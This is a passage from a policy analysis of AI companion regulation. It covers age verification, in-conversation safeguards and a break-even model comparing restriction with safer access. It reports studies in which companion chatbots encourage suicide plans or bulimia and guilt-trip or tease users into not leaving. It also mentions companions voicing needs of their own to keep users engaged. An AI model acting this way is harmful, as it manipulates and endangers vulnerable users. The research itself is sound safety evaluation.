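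Checking an identity document is more reliable. The user photographs a passport or driver's license, and software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. Many services also compare the photo with a selfie to stop a child from using a parent's license. ITIF notes that some adults have no government ID and that this method reveals the user's real identity. New York therefore requires companies to offer at least two methods, including one that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. For example, an outside service could inspect the document and report only that the user is over 18.

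In face estimation, software trained on photos of people of known age guesses a user's age from a selfie, without needing to know who they are. ITIF reports that software from Yoti, a company that sells it, has a success rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds, but Yoti has published that rate for recognizing these teenagers as under 25, not under 18. ITIF also says that accuracy varies with image quality, age, gender and region of birth. In an independent evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2024, even the best software was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of photos.

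The cut-off age for flagging someone matters as much as the software's accuracy. Suppose the software's guesses follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with a standard deviation of three years. The table shows the share of people it would flag at three cut-offs.

| True age | Flags anyone who looks under 18 | Under 21 | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 63% | 91% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 25% | 63% | 95% |
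| 30 | Almost none | 0.1% | 5% |

The software would miss more than a third of 17-year-olds if the cut-off were 18. Raising the cut-off to 25 would catch nearly all of them but also flag almost every 20-year-old. A company can therefore advertise a very high success rate with teenagers while sending most young adults to a second check.

A company can also predict age from behavior. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT uses "behavioral and account-level signals", such as how long an account has existed and the times of day when the person is active. If it estimates that someone is a minor, ChatGPT gives them its under-18 version, with more filters. An adult mistaken for a minor can take a selfie to prove their age. Most adults never have to do anything, which makes this the least disruptive method. But the company has to analyze people's habits, and the method may misjudge adults who are active at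 the same times as students.

Prediction also works poorly for new accounts, because there is little behavior to examine. New York's law requires a company to establish that a user is an adult before turning on the barred features. A company that relied on prediction would have to start every new user in New York on the restricted version or use another check at sign-up. The attorney general may also decide that prediction alone isn't reliable enough.

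### Evasion and privacy

Tests of age checks usually measure error rates among people who cooperate. A teenager who wants a companion can borrow a parent's account, ask an older friend to take the selfie, or use a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be somewhere else. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, the VPN provider Proton reported that sign-ups rose by more than 1,400%. Many of the new customers were probably adults avoiding the check, so the increase doesn't show how many minors evaded it. Some people also got past a face check on the chat platform Discord by showing it a video game character.

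No study appears to have measured how many minors evade age checks on companion apps. The minors most determined to evade a check are probably also among the most attached to their companions, so it may miss some of the children it is most meant to protect. A 14-year-old who passes as 25 also gets the adult version, without the protections that companies provide for teenagers, such as OpenAI's rules against romantic language.

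Bernstein replies that regulation only has to make companies exclude minors by default, not stop every child. The government could also require Apple and Google to remove apps that don't comply, including foreign ones. This would probably stop many casual users, but it wouldn't affect websites or companions that people run on their own computers, and those may be the least safe substitutes.

Age checks pose a greater privacy risk for companions than for most products, because a leak could connect someone's name to their most intimate conversations. New York requires companies to delete age-check data immediately after use, unless another law requires them to keep it. This reduces the risk, but only if every contractor complies. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor that handled age appeals. Many people who appeal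 are adults wrongly flagged as minors, so inaccurate checks also create a privacy problem.

### Errors among 100,000 users

A fairly accurate age check can still make many mistakes. Suppose a companion has 100,000 users, of whom 10% are minors, which is close to the share among Character.AI's American accounts, according to the state attorneys general. A check that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults would miss 1,000 minors and wrongly flag 4,500 adults.

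| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults | 4,500 | 85,500 | 90,000 |
| Total | 13,500 | 86,500 | 100,000 |

The check misses 1,000 minors and flags 4,500 adults, who make up a third of everyone it flags. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If only 2% of users were minors, the same check would flag 1,800 minors and 4,900 adults, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would be adults. On a service with 21 million users, 10% of them minors, the check would miss 210,000 minors and flag 945,000 adults.

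A stricter check misses fewer minors but wrongly flags more adults. Suppose a new setting catches 97% of minors but flags 15% of adults. The check now misses 300 minors instead of 1,000, but it flags 13,500 adults instead of 4,500. For each additional minor it catches, it wrongly flags about 13 more adults.

Appeals correct some of these mistakes and add others. Suppose that, at the original setting, 80% of the wrongly flagged adults prove their age with a selfie or an ID. That leaves 900 adults with the restricted version, and the other 3,600 have had to hand over sensitive information. If 10% of the flagged minors also pass, perhaps with a parent's license, the number of minors who get through rises from 1,000 to 1,900.

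By contrast, if the parents of 40% of minors set ITIF's child flag, it would miss 6,000 minors but flag hardly any adults. Legislators who think companions are very dangerous for most children will find missing that many minors unacceptable. Those who think serious harm is rare, and that worried parents can identify the children at risk, may prefer the flag.

These errors matter less if the restricted version is still useful. Under New York's law, a wrongly flagged adult keeps a working chatbot, though someone who regards it as a partner may still lose the relationship. Under a ban like the GUARD Act, the same adult loses the companion until they can prove their age. A stricter check is therefore easier to justify when people who fail it get a restricted version than when they are banned. Offering a restricted version may also make the check more accurate, because a 15-year-old who can still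 get help with homework has less reason to borrow a parent's passport.

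## Safeguards during the conversation

Most tests of in-conversation safeguards measure whether a chatbot reacts correctly to a simulated user. They show large differences between products, and companion apps do badly. There is much less evidence that safeguards help real users. That evidence is especially limited for regular reminders that the companion is not human, which two state laws already require.

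### What New York and California require

New York's earlier companion law and California's SB 243 both cover chatbots that can keep up a humanlike relationship with a user over time. The two laws took effect before New York passed its 2026 ban on certain features for minors.

| | New York's companion law | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
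| Notice that the companion is not human | For all users, at the start of use (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours of continued use | For anyone who could reasonably mistake it for a person; for known minors, also every three hours |
| Break prompt | None | For known minors, every three hours |
| Crises | A protocol to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service | A published protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, with referral to a crisis service |
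| Sexual content | No rule | Reasonable measures to keep explicit images and sexual encouragement from known minors |
| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detecting a crisis. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because the software had become oversensitive, and it does not measure what happened to users after the referral.

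### Reminders that the companion is not human

Legislators hope that people who remember their companion is a chatbot will become less dependent on it. In an opinion paper published in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the evidence does not support this. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway (UW-Milwaukee, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Manoli and colleagues found the same in their interviews.

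Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so, they believe, won't judge them or gossip. Confiding strengthens attachment, so reminding people that the chatbot isn't human could encourage them to confide more and deepen the dependence the reminder was meant to prevent. It could also make a lonely person sadder. One person in the study by Nguyen and colleagues told a companion, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI," because there seemed to be nobody else.

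Campos-Castillo describes a more extreme danger in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026). Someone who is reminded that their only companion can't be reached in this reality might think of suicide as a way to join it. One young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message, but this doesn't show that a reminder has ever caused it.

The argument that reminders sadden users is more convincing than the argument that they lead users to confide more. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) links people's willingness to confide in a companion with greater dependence, but it isn't clear why a reminder would make users confide more if they already know that the companion is a program. A reminder can still hurt these users by drawing attention to a fact they would rather not dwell on.

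There is also some reason to think that reminding people a companion is a machine could help. In the trial by Guingrich and Graziano, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had more effect on their relationships with family and friends. A reminder that made a companion seem less humanlike might weaken that effect. But it may only reinforce people's knowledge that the companion is a machine, without changing how they react to it.

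No published experiment appears to have tested regular reminders on companion users. The closest is a study of political persuasion, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), in which about 1,500 people talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw a notice that it was trying to persuade them. The label made almost no difference to whether people knew they were talking to a chatbot, since 98% knew without it, compared with 99% in the other groups. The persuasion notice, however, made the chatbot less persuasive.

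This suggests that a notice works better when it gives people new information. A companion app could disclose that the company earns more when users stay longer, though nobody seems to have tested such a notice either.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to be less harmful in calm conversations and want researchers to study when an app should withhold them. New York's three-hour interval is the same whatever the user is talking about. It also rarely applies. In the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so participants would have seen only the notice at the start of use.

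*Disclosure By Design* (2026) proposes that a chatbot should always identify itself as an AI when a user asks. This would help a confused person without interrupting someone who isn't confused, but it wouldn't help anyone who never asks because they are convinced the companion is alive.

### Break prompts and time limits

A break prompt suggests that the user stop for a while, and a time limit stops them whether or not they agree. Both could reduce dependence if attachment grows with time spent. *How AI Companionship Develops* gives some support for this, since it consistently linked engagement to a closer bond, even when people didn't share anything very personal.

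*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) reviews the best evidence on prompts, which comes from other phone apps. The app One Sec makes people wait briefly before a chosen app opens and lets them cancel. In a field experiment with 280 people, it reduced how often they opened the chosen apps by 57% over six weeks. Smartwatch prompts reduced screen time at first, but the effect faded over two weeks.

One Sec interrupts people before they start using an app. California's break prompt appears three hours into a conversation, when stopping is probably harder because people are absorbed in an intimate exchange. A short wait before the companion opens might therefore work better than the prompt. But the wait could frustrate someone who opens the app in distress, so the app would need to show a crisis line during it.

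There is better evidence that a long break can help. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, although the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.03). They also spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

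But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and some of them said that without it, they had asked other people for help. A housebound person whose companion is their main company may have nobody to ask, and might simply be lonelier for two weeks. A prompt that people can dismiss also achieves far less than two weeks of abstinence. The trial by Zhao and colleagues is a good reason to test breaks on companion users, but it doesn't show that break prompts work.

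### Crisis detection and referral

To handle a crisis, a chatbot has to detect that a user may be in danger and respond well. A good response might include asking about the danger, arguing against any harmful plan, and directing the person to a crisis line or someone they trust. Companies can use separate software to scan for warning signs or train the model to detect them.

Companion apps have responded badly to crisis messages for some time. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky.

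*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent products. A language model played six people, including teenagers and an elderly widow, with either passive thoughts of suicide or an explicit plan. The simulated users talked with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants, holding ten 20-turn conversations for each combination, or 960 in all. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviors, such as encouraging a plan or discouraging contact with other people, and seven protective ones.

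| Product | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behavior |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The "Bully Cheerleader" was a deliberately hostile choice, but the "Therapist", the character a person in crisis might trust most, had the worst result. The companion apps also gave crisis referrals less often than the general assistants (5.4% versus 82.9%). Grok's result shows that being a general assistant doesn't make a product safe. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from the underlying models, the companies' instructions or other design choices.

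A chatbot could recognize a crisis and still respond unsafely. Grok fully recognized the danger in 85% of its conversations but repeatedly behaved harmfully in almost as many. A company could therefore advertise a very accurate crisis detector while its chatbot still encouraged the user's plan.

Several products also did worse when the danger was more obvious. The Character.AI characters fully recognized the crisis in 62–88% of conversations about passive thoughts, but in only 17–28% of those about an explicit plan. Grok's rate of repeated harmful behavior rose from 65% to 100%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the safest product overall, showed at least one harmful behavior in nearly half of its conversations.

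These scores depend heavily on the judge, GPT-5.4, which may favor GPT-5.5 because the same company makes both. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful and protective behaviors, but that review doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The simulated users also spoke as people in Singapore do, sometimes in Singlish, which some products may handle worse than others. The gap between the best and worst products is probably too wide for these problems to explain, but they could easily change the order of products with similar scores.

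Suicide is only one of the dangers. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested how Replika responds to nine simulated users. The users had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or identified as incels, members of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them. Each treated Replika as a boyfriend or girlfriend and chatted about everyday life before raising anything risky. The researchers used 25 risky scenarios and collected 1,674 exchanges, each a message and Replika's reply.

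Juneja and Lomidze classified 15.2% of the replies as harmful. The rate was 62.5% when users with eating disorders described trying to make up for what they had eaten, 56.2% when users with post-traumatic stress discussed alcohol or drugs, and 31.2% when incels described violent fantasies. Replika's replies mostly expressed curiosity and care and almost never disapproval, so they often went along with the user. The scenarios were designed to provoke bad replies, so 15.2% is not the rate in ordinary use. Still, the results show that a company could satisfy both state laws' crisis rules on suicide and self-harm while its companion encouraged a user's bulimia.

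All of these tests measure what the chatbot wrote. Because the users are simulated, the tests can't show whether a referral would lead someone to call a crisis line or feel better afterward. Real users interviewed by Tang and colleagues reacted to referrals in very different ways, and some found them alienating. A company could find out whether referrals help by randomly varying their wording and following up with the users who agree to it.

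### Alerts to parents and other contacts

If a person in crisis doesn't act on a referral, an alert can bring in someone else, who may be able to sit with them or remove whatever they planned to use. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting parents link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and can notify the parents. Such an alert might have given Adam Raine's parents a chance to intervene.

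False alerts are the main difficulty, because acute danger is rare. Suppose 100,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 100 of them are in acute danger in a given month. A detector that catches 90% of those in danger and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 90 correct alerts and 999 false ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alerts, but only by reading teenagers' most private conversations.

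A false alert can cause harm. A teenager whose parents learn about a dark joke or a secret relationship may stop confiding in anyone. Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and for them an alert to another trusted adult would be safer. Adult users could choose a contact while they are well, an arrangement similar to the agreements that Dworkin compares to Odysseus and the mast. Alerting that contact is much easier to justify than contacting relatives without permission. No published trial appears to have measured whether alerts prevent self-harm or how often they damage a family's trust.

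### Less flattery and fewer claims of feeling

Companies can also change how a companion talks in ordinary conversations, before any crisis. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes interviews with people whose companions kept expressing needs of their own. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion turned the conversation to its own needs. This makes users feel responsible for the companion, which gives them another reason not to leave.

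Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that AI companions for teenagers avoid implying that they have needs the user must meet. A company could follow this advice and still offer a friendly companion, such as one that asks about a user's exam but doesn't claim to have missed them all day.

Making the companion less warm in general is a bigger change. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so making an effusive companion slightly less warm could make people more attached to it. A company would have to make it considerably less warm and check attachment afterwards.

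A companion that flatters users less must also disagree with them honestly more often. A companion that stops calling a user brilliant but still approves of a plan to skip meals is no safer. Replika's replies almost never expressed disapproval, which suggests that a lack of disagreement was a large part of its problem.

### Making it easy to leave

Companion apps often press users to stay when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp had GPT-4o chat briefly with six popular apps and then say goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty or suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others hinted at something interesting to come. A few described physically holding the user back.

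The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, never did it, so companies can evidently build a companion that lets users leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied the companion's reply to the goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies also kept people longer than the neutral one.

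People stayed because the companion's hint that it had more to say made them curious, or because other tactics made them angry enough to answer back, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many were polite about it. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect does not depend on a long relationship.

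This is some of the strongest evidence on any safeguard because it comes from randomized experiments on people's actual behavior. But the outcome was about an extra minute in a single paid session, which doesn't show that people become dependent or lonelier when an app does this every night.

Competition probably won't solve the problem. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 70 after a needy one and 74 after one that described grabbing the user's arm. It was 43 after the hint at something more to say, which was not significantly different from neutral. Companies have a commercial reason to drop the crudest tactics but keep the hint, which kept people in the conversation longest. A rule against all these tactics would remove that advantage, and regulators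 could check compliance by repeating the audit.

A rule against delaying users who say goodbye would need an exception for emergencies. If someone who has been talking about suicide writes "goodbye", the chatbot should ask whether they are safe. This delays them, but it responds to a danger they have revealed and can lead them to contact another person. An auditor would have to distinguish such safety questions from pleas to stay.

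### When one safeguard works against another

A reply that is safe for one person can be harmful to another. If someone with obsessive–compulsive disorder asks whether they have been contaminated, reassurance relieves the fear for a while but encourages them to ask again. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called SIM-VAIL to find patterns like this. It combines five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as emotional closeness or permission to do something risky.

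Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the resulting 30 users in 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine general-purpose models. A second model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. Overall risk was highest for users with psychosis or mania, and it tended to build up over the conversation, so a test of single replies would miss much of it. Grok 4 had the highest risk and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, though playing the users may have worked in its favor. Newer models were generally safer than older ones, except for the Grok models.

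Weilnhammer and colleagues also found signs of a trade-off when they used a statistical method to look for risks that rise and fall together. The main pattern accounted for 62.4% of the variation and separated good conversations from bad ones in general. A second pattern accounted for 8.5% and separated dependence, avoidance and reassurance-seeking from stigma and harm to others. Among conversations with about the same overall risk, those with more overt harm tended to have less dependence. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that reducing one kind of harm could therefore make another worse.

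This may happen because a company that trains a chatbot never to be harsh can also make it endlessly reassuring, and anxious users may then rely on it more. But the pattern comes from comparing different conversations, so it doesn't show that adding a safeguard increases dependence. The main pattern was also much stronger, which suggests that making a chatbot better in general would usually reduce both kinds of harm. To test the trade-off directly, researchers could add one safeguard to a model and measure overt harm and dependence before and after. SIM-VAIL didn't test companion apps, where the trade-off could be larger because their makers sell closeness.

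Safeguards also create other conflicts. Limiting a chatbot's memory, as New York will for minors, may prevent attachment but hide warning signs. Parental alerts can protect a teenager in danger, but a teenager who expects them may move to an app that doesn't send any. A regulator that checks only how a company handles crises could therefore miss the harm that the company's safeguards cause elsewhere.

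### Whether safeguards make an unsafe product look acceptable

Some critics see safeguards as a way to make a dangerous product respectable. A companion that displays a crisis line may still encourage users to depend on it, and its maker can point to the crisis line when parents or judges ask questions. Filters on "light" cigarettes similarly reassured smokers without making smoking much safer. Bernstein would instead recall such companions for minors. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media argues that attachment is the purpose of the design, and if he is right, a pop-up every three hours does very little to solve the problem.

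The test by Liao and colleagues gives these critics some support, because companion apps did badly in mid-2026, months after both state laws had taken effect. But the researchers were in Singapore, and the apps may have offered users in New York and California more protection.

Defenders of safeguards can reply that nearly every current proposal still lets adults use companions. For those adults, the alternative to a companion with safeguards is usually the same companion without them. The best products in the test were also much safer than the worst, which shows that better crisis responses are possible with existing technology. Regulators could combine safeguards with recalls by allowing a companion on the market only if it passes such a test.

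The critics' objection is much stronger against weak safeguards, such as reminders, because under MacCoun's formula even a small rise in use could cancel their benefit. Nobody has measured whether safeguards attract new users. Until someone does, a government could require safeguards but forbid companies from advertising them as proof of safety.

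## Comparing the policies for three kinds of user

Restriction works best when even a safer companion would do real harm, people lose little by going without, and few of them move to something worse. Nobody has measured these quantities for companions, so the harm figures in this comparison are illustrative. On plausible guesses, there is a good case for restricting access for teenagers who have other company, if age checks work, while safer access is better for most isolated older people. For someone developing delusions, the choice depends on whether safeguards stop the chatbot from agreeing with the delusions.

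### A break-even calculation

The calculation covers 100 hypothetical people who would use a companion if nothing stopped them. Each person's net harm is the harm minus the benefit, compared with never having used one. A negative number means the person is better off.

Under restriction, a share *s* of these people move to unregulated products, at a net harm of *U* each. The rest go without and bear a loss *L*, such as grief for a companion they already had. *L* leaves out the help a companion would have given them, because the net harm of using one already counts that help. Under safer access, *n* times as many people use the product, at a net harm of *S* each. For each of the original 100 people, the two policies produce:

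restriction: *sU* + (1 − *s*)*L*

safer access: *nS*

The second line is MacCoun's total harm with the amount of use folded into *S*. If *U* is greater than *L*, restriction does less harm when

*s* < (*nS* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Suppose *U* is 10, *S* is 4, *L* is 1 and *n* is 1.2. Safer access then produces 480 units of harm, because 120 people suffer 4 each. Restriction produces less harm (370 units) if 30 of the 100 move to unregulated products, but more (550 units) if 50 do. The two policies produce equal harm if 3.8/9 of the 100, or about 42%, move.

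If better safeguards lower *S* to 2, safer access produces only 240 units, and the break-even share falls to 16%. A ban that 30% of people evade would then be the wrong choice, although it was the right one with the weaker safeguards.

Even if nobody moved, restriction would win only if *nS* were greater than *L*. So if safer use is a net benefit and *L* is not negative, restriction never wins on this count. *L* could be negative if losing a companion led someone to make a friend they otherwise would not have made. If *nS* is greater than *U*, restriction wins however many people move. That could happen if safeguards barely reduced harm but attracted many new users, as "light" cigarettes may have done.

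### What people did after online bans

The best measurements of substitution come from pornography. Since 2023, 25 US states have required adult sites to verify users' ages. Pornhub, the largest site, responded by blocking all users in most of those states, including adults, while its two biggest rivals ignored the laws. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people to compare states with and without a block.

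Sites that never complied accounted for about half of the time people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites. Of the time spent on compliant sites, 59% continued despite the block, probably through VPNs, 21% moved to noncompliant sites and 21% stopped.

If companion users behaved the same way, only about a fifth would move to unregulated products, well below the 42% threshold. But most of the others would keep using the restricted product, and any minors among them would get the adult version. Suppose 60 of the 100 people keep using it at a net harm of 6 units each, 20 move to unregulated products and 20 go without. Restriction then produces 580 units of harm, against 480 for safer access. If the adult version did only 4 units of harm each, restriction would produce 460, slightly less than safer access. A regulator therefore needs to know how people evade the restriction as well as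 how many do.

Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to fringe sites outside the top 25, which is mildly reassuring to anyone worried that bans drive people to the worst products. But these users had two large, free alternatives, so they had little reason to look further. The panel contained only adults, and the indirect evidence on minors was inconclusive. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their use less than those aged 25 to 44, but use fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without them.

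Search data show why regulators shouldn't judge a ban only by its effect on the blocked product. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior* (an early version of a study by Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026, in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*) found that searches for the main compliant site fell by 51% within three months, while searches for a noncompliant rival rose by 48.1%.

Australia has tried a broader ban. Since December 10, 2025, large social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the ban and about three months after it began. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About half of those who still had one said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

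Compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds then seems to have fallen, from 27% in the spring of 2026 to 6% in June, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*. This was mostly due to a failure to enforce the ban, so the figures are weak evidence of what teenagers would do if platforms actually shut them out.

There is no sign so far that the ban pushed children toward AI companions. eSafety found no significant change in how often they used chatbots, although the share who used messaging apps daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) surveyed 408 adolescents after the ban began. Depending on the age group, 23–40% said they were spending less time with AI companions, and only 8–12% said more. But few of these adolescents had lost anything they needed to replace, because the groups included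 people aged 16 and over, whom the ban did not cover, and more than 85% of the younger ones were still using restricted platforms.

Barnes and colleagues also compared adolescents just below and just above the age limit. With only 87 people close enough to the limit, they could not tell whether the law had greatly reduced daily use, greatly increased it or left it unchanged. Researchers could study Character.AI's ban in much the same way, but they would need many more people near the age limit.

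A ban on AI companions could be easier to enforce than a ban on social media, since someone can give up a companion without waiting for anyone else. Australian teenagers said they would quit social media platforms if about two-thirds of their peers did, because quitting alone means losing touch with friends.

Evidence on companions themselves is mostly individual accounts. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) describes adults who moved their companions from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Gemini, Le Chat or models on their own computers, usually by copying memory logs and instructions. One said the companion on Grok was the same but "maybe a little less poetic". Claude did far better than Grok in the crisis test by Liao and colleagues, so moving can make users safer or less safe, depending on where they go.

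After China's rules took effect, some users rebuilt their companions with their own software, while others canceled subscriptions or left, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026). One user, advised to rebuild a companion locally, replied, "I do not have a computer." Others may not want a copy, since Lai found that many users who objected to losing GPT-4o believed their companion could not exist on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Strong attachment can therefore make the loss greater and also keep people from moving to a replacement.

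### Illustrative thresholds for the three users

The table keeps *U* at 10 and varies the other quantities. Each row describes a policy for many people like the user named.

| User and guess | *S* | *L* | *n* | Restriction wins if fewer than this share move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-year-old: companion crowds out friends | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 14-year-old: safeguards prevent much of this | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 22% |
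| 70-year-old: companion eases loneliness | −1 | 2 | 1.2 | Restriction never wins |
| 70-year-old: companion replaces visits | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Adult with delusions: chatbot agrees with them | 8 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| Adult with delusions: safeguards work | 2 | 1 | 1 | 11% |

### A 14-year-old with friends at school

This teenager has other people to talk to, so going without a companion should do them little harm. ECONtribute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) reports that Australian teenagers who obeyed the social media ban said they were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends. Losing a companion could cause similar boredom but would rarely cut anyone off from their friends. A value of 1 for *L* is still a guess, and it would be too low for a teenager already attached to a particular character.

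It is less clear how much harm safer use does to minors, because there are hardly any experiments on them. Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025) presents an open letter, signed by about 1,200 people, that calls for a ban on these companions for under-18s. The letter argues that children learn empathy and compromise from the friction of real relationships, and that a chatbot designed to agree with them removes that friction. This is plausible, but the letter has no trial to support it.

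Teenagers' own accounts provide some support for this. *What Parents Can See* (2026), which examines Reddit posts, quotes one teenager who wrote, "I just don't interact with real people now." But many of the teenagers who described an AI as a friend also said they lacked human friends, so their experience may not apply to a child who has several.

Companions also have benefits, which would lower *S*. One young person quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues said many teenagers use the apps for "comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026) says Character.AI's ban ended playful and creative experiments along with the risky conversations.

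Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* makes a stronger claim, that restrictions could cut off a mental health lifeline. It cites a study of women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Their anxiety scores fell by 30% with daily chatbot use and 45% with psychotherapy. The study is weak evidence of how an AI companion affects a 14-year-old with friends.

If companions crowd out friends even with safeguards, restriction is the better policy unless more than 56% of these teenagers move to unregulated products. A mildly curious child probably won't go to much trouble to find a companion, so an age limit with a working check would be better in this case. If safeguards halve the harm, the threshold falls to 22%, and the better policy depends on how many evade the limit. If safer use is harmless fun, restriction is the worse policy.

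A ban would leave most children using the product anyway, and perhaps hiding it, if age checks were as weak as Australia's have been. Among children who used social media, the share whose parents didn't know they used it rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the Australian ban. Legislators who can't enforce an age limit would do better to require a safer version for everyone.

### An isolated 70-year-old

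According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Navigating the Promise and Peril of AI Companions for Older Adults*, about a third of older people report feeling isolated, and brief chats over a week have eased loneliness, especially among the most isolated. The survey in Guangzhou is consistent with this, but the month-long trials found little average benefit in other groups. It is not known whether the benefit lasts for a year.

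If it does, *S* is negative and restriction cannot be the better policy. An increase in use is then beneficial, because each new user gains. Restriction is also not the better policy if the lasting effect is zero, because people would be no better off without a companion and current users would grieve its loss.

The main risk is that relatives and care workers treat the companion as a replacement and visit less. The Harvard Business School AI Institute warns that this could undermine the social ties known to help delay dementia. If *S* rises to 3 for this reason, restriction is the better policy when fewer than 20% of users move to another service. The share could be that low because someone who finds technology difficult may not be able to rebuild a companion elsewhere.

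But taking away the companion would not bring the visitors back. A better response is to keep the companion and arrange regular human contact, which would lower *S* directly. A government could fund visits under either policy, so it shouldn't count their benefit as an advantage of restriction.

Safer access is therefore the better policy under most assumptions. The case for it is weaker if the person develops dementia with delusions, because an agreeable chatbot might reinforce the delusions.

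### An adult with emerging delusions

Psychiatric Times compares conversations in which a chatbot reinforces a delusion to a *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share. The case reports make this danger credible but can't show how common it is. There is also no good evidence on how people with delusions fare after losing an AI companion.

If the chatbot keeps agreeing with the delusion, *S* might be 8, and restriction is better unless more than 78% of users move to another product that is just as agreeable. If safeguards work, and the chatbot questions the belief and helps bring in a doctor or relative, *S* might be 2. Restriction is then better only if fewer than 11% move. Keeping the share that low would be hard, because someone who believes the chatbot is a deity might go to great lengths to find it again.

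*L* is especially uncertain here. Losing a chatbot that agrees with everything might help the person recover. If *L* were −2, the threshold with working safeguards would rise from 11% to 33%. But the person might take the loss as proof of a conspiracy and get worse. If *L* were 5, restriction could not do better than working safeguards, and its threshold against failing safeguards would drop from 78% to 60%.

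Until a company has shown that its safeguards work in long conversations, it should suspend companion features for a user who shows clear signs of a delusion and help that person reach someone they trust. The suspension should be temporary and based on what the person says, not on a diagnosis. Once the safeguards have passed realistic tests, the case for suspension becomes much weaker.

### What the calculation leaves out

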